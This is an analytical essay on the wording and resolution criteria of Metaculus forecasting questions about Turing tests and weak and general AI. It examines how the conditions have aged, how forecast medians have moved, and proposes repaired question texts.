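> **When will the first program that can pass a 25-minute Turing test become available?** The purpose of this question is to track what computer programs can do. It borrows the questioning time and pass mark of the Loebner Prize's silver medal in 2018, but does not depend on that contest or on anyone awarding a medal. Where the text is ambiguous, the reading that best fits this purpose applies. In a qualifying test, each judge exchanges typed messages with one program and one person at the same time, on any topic, for at least 25 minutes in total. The judges know that one of the two is a program, and earn more for a correct verdict than for a wrong one. At least 30 judges must give a verdict on the program, and the organiser must publish the rules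 and all the verdicts. The testers may give the program any instructions or persona. A program passes if at least half of its judges take it for the person. This question resolves as the date on which the first program to pass became available to the public, or the date of the test if that came first. If nobody has published a pass by 31 December 2035, the three council members named on this page each give the date on which, in their judgement, the first program that would probably have passed became available, or answer "later than 2035". This question then resolves as the middle of the three answers. If a member cannot serve, the remaining members choose a replacement by 31 January 2036. If none remain, Metaculus' administrators choose all three. If the council has not given three answers by 31 March 2036, this question is annulled.

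The draft requires more judges than the Loebner contest had because any organiser's test can count. With only four judges, a program as weak as ELIZA would have a 23% chance of passing each test, so it would eventually pass by luck if enough tests were run. With 30 judges, the chance falls to about one in 900. Paying judges for correct verdicts partly makes up for using the general public instead of Loebner's academics and journalists, and payment is easier to check than expertise.

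A writer who wants to forecast the medal itself needs a different question, one that names the prize in the headline and ends its fallback clause with a simple last step, such as "If no contest takes place for 24 months, this question is annulled."

**The contest ends.** The redrafted question carries on unchanged. Forecasters don't need to know anything about AISB's finances or Loebner's death.

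**The contest returns under a new organiser.** If the new organiser gives four judges five minutes each and awards a silver medal, the question stays open. The purpose paragraph and the conditions decide whether the new contest counts, even if some forecasters object. If it meets the conditions, it counts like any other test, whoever owns the name.

**Someone publishes a similar study.** Jones and Bergen's study would not qualify, because even its longer rounds lasted only 15 minutes. Administrators would not have to debate whether that is close enough. The weakness is that a program may be able to pass for years without anyone running a 25-minute test. In that case, the council could use the shorter studies as evidence in 2036 and choose a date well before then.

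At least one of the council's three members will likely become unavailable before the question ends, because it runs for about fourteen years. If each member has an 8% chance of becoming unavailable each year, the same invented rate as for sources, the chance that all three can still serve at the end is about 3%. The chance that at least one can is about 67%, so in a third of cases Metaculus would have to appoint a new council. The new members could work from the purpose paragraph, but forecasters in 2021 could not have known who they would be. If they don't answer in time either, the question is annulled.

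## Rewriting a question with several parts: Metaculus's AGI questions

Metaculus question 3479, about the first "weakly general" AI system, resolves only when four conditions are all met, one of which refers to the Loebner silver medal. Rewriting it would affect more people than rewriting the medal question, which had five forecasters. About 1,800 people have forecast on question 3479, and journalists report its median as the date when human-like AI will arrive.

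### Four conditions and one system

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened the question on 18 January 2020 with a closing date of 1 January 2200. A user of the same name wrote the question about the 2019/2020 Winograd contest. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) preserves the text as it stood in 2023. To qualify, an AI system must:

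1. "reliably" pass a Turing test "of the type" needed for the Loebner silver medal;
2. score at least 90% on a "robust version" of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande or a comparable dataset on which people score 90% or more;
3. reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college admissions exam, from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
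4. learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

One "unified" system has to do all four tasks. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or name the objects on the screen while it plays. This rule excludes a bundle of specialised programs under one name. The tasks have little in common, so a single system that manages all of them can probably do many other things.

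The question can resolve through a direct demonstration or through a "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system meets the conditions. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses decide by majority vote. The author doesn't have to name the experts beforehand, and the rules don't provide for replacing the author, although the question could stay open for another 173 years.

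The answer is the date when somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the ruling comes later. If the three voters decided in 2028 that a system announced in 2026 had qualified, the question would resolve as 2026.

### Checking the conditions one by one

| Condition | Does the source still exist? | Does the wording allow a substitute? | Evidence on record |
|---|---|---|---|
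| Loebner silver | No, the contest ended in 2019 | Yes, a test "of the type" | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test, but the last silver rules required 25 minutes |
| Winograd, 90% | Yes, but the answers to WinoGrande's test set are private | Yes, a comparable dataset | A specially trained system scored 91.3% on WinoGrande in 2021 |
| SAT mathematics | Yes, as old papers | Only another paper from about the same years | GPT-4 scored above the mark, but nobody has shown how many SAT exams it had seen |
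| Montezuma's Revenge | Yes | No | OpenAI's Operator struggled with the exact task |

The Loebner condition avoids the worst fault of the medal question because the words "of the type" mean that nobody has to award anything. An administrator must still decide which year's rules define the type. The word "reliably" is also unclear. A program could win silver by fooling two of four judges on one day, and the condition doesn't specify how many tests or judges would make a pass reliable.

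*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes this as the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. When the post appeared in May 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four conditions by July 2024, which the post calls hard to imagine. It also quotes Steve Worswick, the creator of the chatbot Mitsuku, on how a program can give itself away by knowing too much, such as the exact population of Norway. The same system therefore has to hide its knowledge from the Loebner judges and display it on the SAT. Prompting can probably achieve this, since the persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success rate in Jones and Bergen's study.

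The Winograd condition depends on the word "robust". RoBERTa had passed 90% on the original schemas two months before the question opened, so counting that score would have made the condition pointless. The first system to pass 90% on WinoGrande had special training for such questions and could not have played an Atari game. An administrator needs a score from the same system that meets the other conditions, but developers may not publish one for a test this old. Anyone with access to the system can easily get a score by running WinoGrande's 1,267 public validation questions.

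The College Board has replaced the paper SAT with a digital one, but the old papers survive. The SAT condition is now harder to check than to meet, because developers rarely publish their training data and outsiders can't tell how many SAT exams a system was trained on. By December 2024, a simpler Metaculus question, *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT*, had closed with a community prediction of 70% from 394 forecasters but was still waiting for an administrator to settle it.

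Testing a program on Montezuma's Revenge needs no organiser, and old Atari games run on ordinary computers. The game is hard for programs that learn by trial and error because the player must complete long sequences of moves before scoring any points. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes several days of tests on Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, and concludes that the condition was "now satisfied per its original intention", even though Operator struggled with the exact challenge. That is an argument for a more generous condition, but it does not show that Operator met this one, which specifies a game, a number of rooms and a time limit.

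The word "learn" is also a problem when applied to language models. They have probably read guides to the game, so a model that explores all the rooms may be following instructions it has already seen. The text doesn't rule this out or specify whether the 100 hours include play during the model's training.

Forecasters don't seem to have thought the game alone would take long. In late 2025, the 62 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) gave a median date of 29 April 2026 for learning it in under 30 minutes, a limit 200 times stricter than 100 hours. At about the same time, the median date for question 3479 was almost 18 months later. The two groups of forecasters differ, but the gap suggests that people expected delay from the other conditions or from the need for one system to meet them all. One trader on the Manifold market *Will we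 reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* bet on No because of both the game and the "unified system" requirement.

### The tally of February 2026

On 14 February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, tallied the four conditions in a post on X, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the equivalent of the Loebner test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

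The tally combines three models, but the question requires one system. GPT-3 is also a poor choice for the Winograd condition because it scored below 90% on both the original schemas and WinoGrande. GPT-4.5's pass came from five-minute conversations, and OpenAI has since withdrawn the model, so nobody can easily test it on the other conditions. For the SAT, the tally gives the required mark as 75% instead of the 75th percentile, and it omits the requirement to work from images and the limit on training data.

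Most of these objections don't undermine Mollick's broader point. Newer models are better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, and one of them could probably do what the three older models did separately. But resolving a question with 1,800 forecasters requires a record of a single system passing every test, and the tally doesn't provide one.

In March 2026 Mollick, citing a post by Stefan Schubert, added that forecasters now expected weak AGI to arrive later than they had before ChatGPT came out. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) attributes the later forecasts to uncertainty about the definitions and how to verify results. The history of the question's text supports that explanation.

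### What Metaculus changed and what it left

Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was originally about "artificial general intelligence". That phrase is still in the question's old web address, and the original criteria defined "an artificial general intelligence". By 2023 the headline referred to a "weakly general AI system" and the criteria defined an "AI system". The wording probably changed because Matthew Barnett had opened a more demanding question, number 5121, in August 2020, and the two needed different names.

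The conditions changed less. The limit of fewer than ten SAT exams disappeared at some point after the 2023 copy, apparently without a note to forecasters. Removing it made sense because nobody could check it, but the change also allowed systems that the old text had excluded. A copy of question 3479 from March 2026 still named the Loebner Silver Prize, more than six years after the last contest and about a year after Metaculus resolved the medal question as Ambiguous.

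Question 5121 avoids the Loebner Prize by describing its own Turing test. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* reproduces the criteria as of February 2026. One unified system must:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio, and the judges try to expose the machine with difficult questions;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from about 2021, or its equivalent, by following instructions written for people;
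- average at least 90% on MMLU, the test of general knowledge;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, on its first submission to each.

The Turing test and the model car each require only one demonstration. Metaculus' administrators judge whether the Turing test was well designed. In the criteria, each task is one that "at least some humans" can do, whereas question 3479 is about tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy.

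Metaculus has edited this question too. MMLU came out in September 2020 and APPS in May 2021, both after the question opened, so neither can have been in the original text. The Manifold market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copied a later version, in which the system also had to score at least 75% on every MMLU subject. By February 2026, the MMLU requirement covered only the average score. If a faulty answer key lowered a system's score on one of the 57 subjects from 95% to 60%, its average would fall by only 0.6 points, but it would fail under the older text.

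The four parts are ageing in different ways:

- **MMLU** is still public, but developers have little reason to report scores on a test their models have mastered. An administrator can run it again.
- **APPS** may contain faulty problems, which could put 90% out of reach, as they may have on SWE-bench Verified. *Forecasting AGI* considers robotics the likely obstacle, provided that APPS doesn't contain too many errors.
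- **The model car** is a product that its manufacturer will eventually stop selling. The link to its instructions already leads to an archived copy from January 2025. This does little harm, since "or the equivalent" allows another kit.
- **The Turing test** has no sponsor to lose, but it has no organiser either. Somebody has to decide to run it.

Barnett later came to see his own definition as outdated. In July 2022 he opened question 11861, on a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. "Long" means at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means that every judge and human participant has an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges try to expose the machine while the human participants try to show that they are human. The question resolves to the date of the first credible document reporting a pass, and administrators can reject tests that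 involved cheating or conflicts of interest.

Barnett's pass mark requires at least half of the judges to rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five human participants, half the judges must each rank the AI above at least one of them. If the AI is a perfect imitator and each judge ranks the six at random, a judge has a one in six chance of putting it last. With four judges, the AI then passes 98% of the time, compared with 69% under the Loebner rule. Barnett's mark is therefore easier for a good imitator to meet, though the conditions are much harder.

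These definitions don't depend on any institution, and they give an administrator far more guidance than "of the type". But a test with expert judges and expert participants is expensive, and the developers with the most reason to pay for one have a conflict of interest. Forecasters may think a test is more likely to happen if it has a committed organiser. In October 2025 Metaculus showed an 85% chance that an AI would complete the Turing test in Kurzweil and Kapor's Long Bets wager before 2030, while the median on question 11861 was May 2029. The rules of the two tests differ, so the wager's organisation can explain only part of the gap.

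### What the medians can tell a reader

| Date of forecast | Question 3479 (weakly general AI) | Question 5121 (general AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open |
| 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2031 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February–March 2026 | April 2028 | April 2033 |
| After mid-May 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

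The figures for 2020 to 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the latest come from Metaculus, where both questions were still open. Question 3479 had an even later median, 23 June 2028, in an early 2026 Metaculus listing. Its latest forecast puts half of the probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029.

From December 2024 to March 2026, the median for question 3479 moved 16 months later, so it was still about two years away at each reading, although AI improved greatly in that time. Forecasts behave like this when people think an event is equally likely in any month, however long they have already waited. If the event arrives at a constant rate *r* per year, the median wait is ln 2 ÷ *r*. A two-year median wait gives a rate of about 0.35 a year, with a quarter of the probability in the first 10 months and a quarter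 after four years. The actual forecast in December 2024 was close to this, with those points at about nine months and nearly five years.

A constant rate fits an event that depends on somebody deciding to run four old tests on one system, whereas a forecast about ability should have moved closer as systems improved. The pattern doesn't prove that forecasters were thinking this way, since they may have been too optimistic in 2024 and corrected themselves. The fall in the median after March 2026 also shows that they were not only waiting for somebody to run the tests.

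Some of the forecasts may be very old. Question 3479 has a lifetime of 180 years, so under Metaculus' default rule for withdrawing old forecasts, a forecast can stand for 18 years without its author revisiting it. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which reduces the effect of old ones on the median, but the figure of 1,800 forecasters overstates how many people are following the question.

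The medians also suggest that superintelligence will arrive before general AI, supposedly the lesser milestone. Another Metaculus question asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median of its 357 forecasters is 28.1. Adding that to September 2027, the median for weak AGI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI in question 5121. In October 2025 the same sum gave July 2030, almost three years before the general AI median at the time. The sum is only a rough check, because medians don't add up exactly and the groups of forecasters differ. But the result makes sense if a system could surpass people at intellectual work before a robot could build the Ferrari. *Forecasting AGI* similarly notes that an AI able to do all purely intellectual work might arrive before the robotics condition is met.

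The headline misleads readers who don't know this. The Decoder wrote that weak AGI should be able to do everything a typical college graduate finds easy, but the criteria require only four such tasks. For question 5121, it mentioned assembling "a car", but the criteria require assembling a model car.

A reader can take the median of question 3479 as a forecast of when somebody will announce a system that administrators accept as meeting its four conditions. It is weak evidence of when AI will be able to meet those conditions, and weaker evidence of when AI will match people at most intellectual work. Changes in the median over a few weeks may be more useful, because the criteria usually stay the same over that time, but a jump can also follow a rumour about how administrators will rule.

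### A repaired version

This version keeps the four abilities and removes the parts that nobody can check:

> **When will the first AI system that can pass these four tests become available?** This question tracks when one general-purpose system can converse like a person, understand ambiguous sentences, do school mathematics and learn a video game. Where the text is ambiguous, the reading that best fits this purpose applies. The same named version of a system must pass all four tests. Testers may change its instructions and let it keep notes, but may not retrain it. (1) In the conversation test, each judge exchanges typed messages with the system and one person at the same time, on any topic, for at least 25 minutes in total. The judges know that one of the two is a program, and earn more for a correct verdict than for a wrong one. The test must produce at least 100 verdicts, and judges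 must take the system for the person in at least 40% of them. (2) The system must answer at least 90% of WinoGrande's public validation questions correctly. (3) The system must score at least 600 on the full mathematics section of a 2016 SAT paper, working only from images of the pages. It may have seen SAT papers in training. (4) The system must explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play, using only the screen and the standard controls. The tester may pause the game while the system decides what to do. The system may have read about the game, but does not qualify if there is published evidence that its developer trained it to play this game. Different people may run the tests at different times, if they publish the full records. This question resolves as the date on which the first version to pass all four became available to the public, even if that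 was before this question opened. If nobody has published four passes by one version before 31 December 2028, the three council members named on this page each give the date on which they think the first version that would probably have passed became available, or answer "later than 2028", and this question resolves as the middle answer. If a member cannot serve, the remaining members choose a replacement by 31 January 2029. If none remain, Metaculus' administrators choose all three. If the council has not given three answers by 31 March 2029, this question is annulled.

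The 40% mark gives "reliably" a meaning. With 100 verdicts, a perfect imitator would fail by chance 46% of the time at the Loebner mark of half, but only about 2% of the time at 40%. A program that fools only 30% of judges would pass the 40% mark about 2% of the time. However, a program can pass at 40% even if judges identify it slightly more often than not.

A developer could still get around the video game condition by training a system on the game in secret. The alternative, counting every hour of play during training, would repeat the mistake of the SAT limit. Few developers have much to gain from training a commercial model on a 1984 game, and the council could take any suspicion into account.

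The deadline is short because a system that can pass all four tests may already exist. The main uncertainty is whether anyone will run them, and the council can answer if nobody does. A short deadline also makes it easier to keep the council together. If each member has an 8% chance of becoming unavailable each year, the chance that all three can still serve is about 61% after two years, compared with 3% for the fourteen-year medal question.

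### What the repair costs

If Metaculus posted the repaired question as a new one, it would start without the forecasts made since 2020. Putting the new text into question 3479 would keep those forecasts, but the graph would show a jump on the day of the edit, and nobody could separate the effect of the new rules from that day's news. The edit would also be unfair to people who had stopped following the question, because they would be scored on conditions they had never seen.

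Most of the changes should make the date earlier. Systems are now allowed to have seen SAT papers, the pass mark for the conversation test is lower, the game can be paused, and the date is when the system became available rather than when somebody described its capabilities. Requiring one frozen version could make the date later, because a looser reading of "unified" might allow a developer to adjust a system between tests.

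Metaculus can measure the rewrite's total effect by keeping both questions open for a few months and inviting the same people to forecast on both. If the old median were September 2027 and the new one September 2026, the rewrite would have made the date a year earlier. A reader could then subtract a year from other recent forecasts on the old question. This adjustment would not work for the 2022 median of October 2042, which probably reflected doubts about AI far more than doubts about who would run the tests.

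The old series is less reliable for comparing forecasts over time than it looks. The 2050 median from early 2020 and the September 2027 median from 2026 already come from forecasts made under different SAT rules and different headlines. A new question would at least make that break visible.

Question 3479 should stay open on its existing terms, because other questions depend on it and its conditions can still be met. It needs one clarification, on which tests count as "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize", and Metaculus should publish it soon. No system has a recorded pass on the Atari game yet, so a ruling on the Turing test cannot decide the answer by itself. If Metaculus waits until a system has passed everything else, the ruling would settle the question, and forecasters would have good reason to suspect that the administrators had chosen the date.
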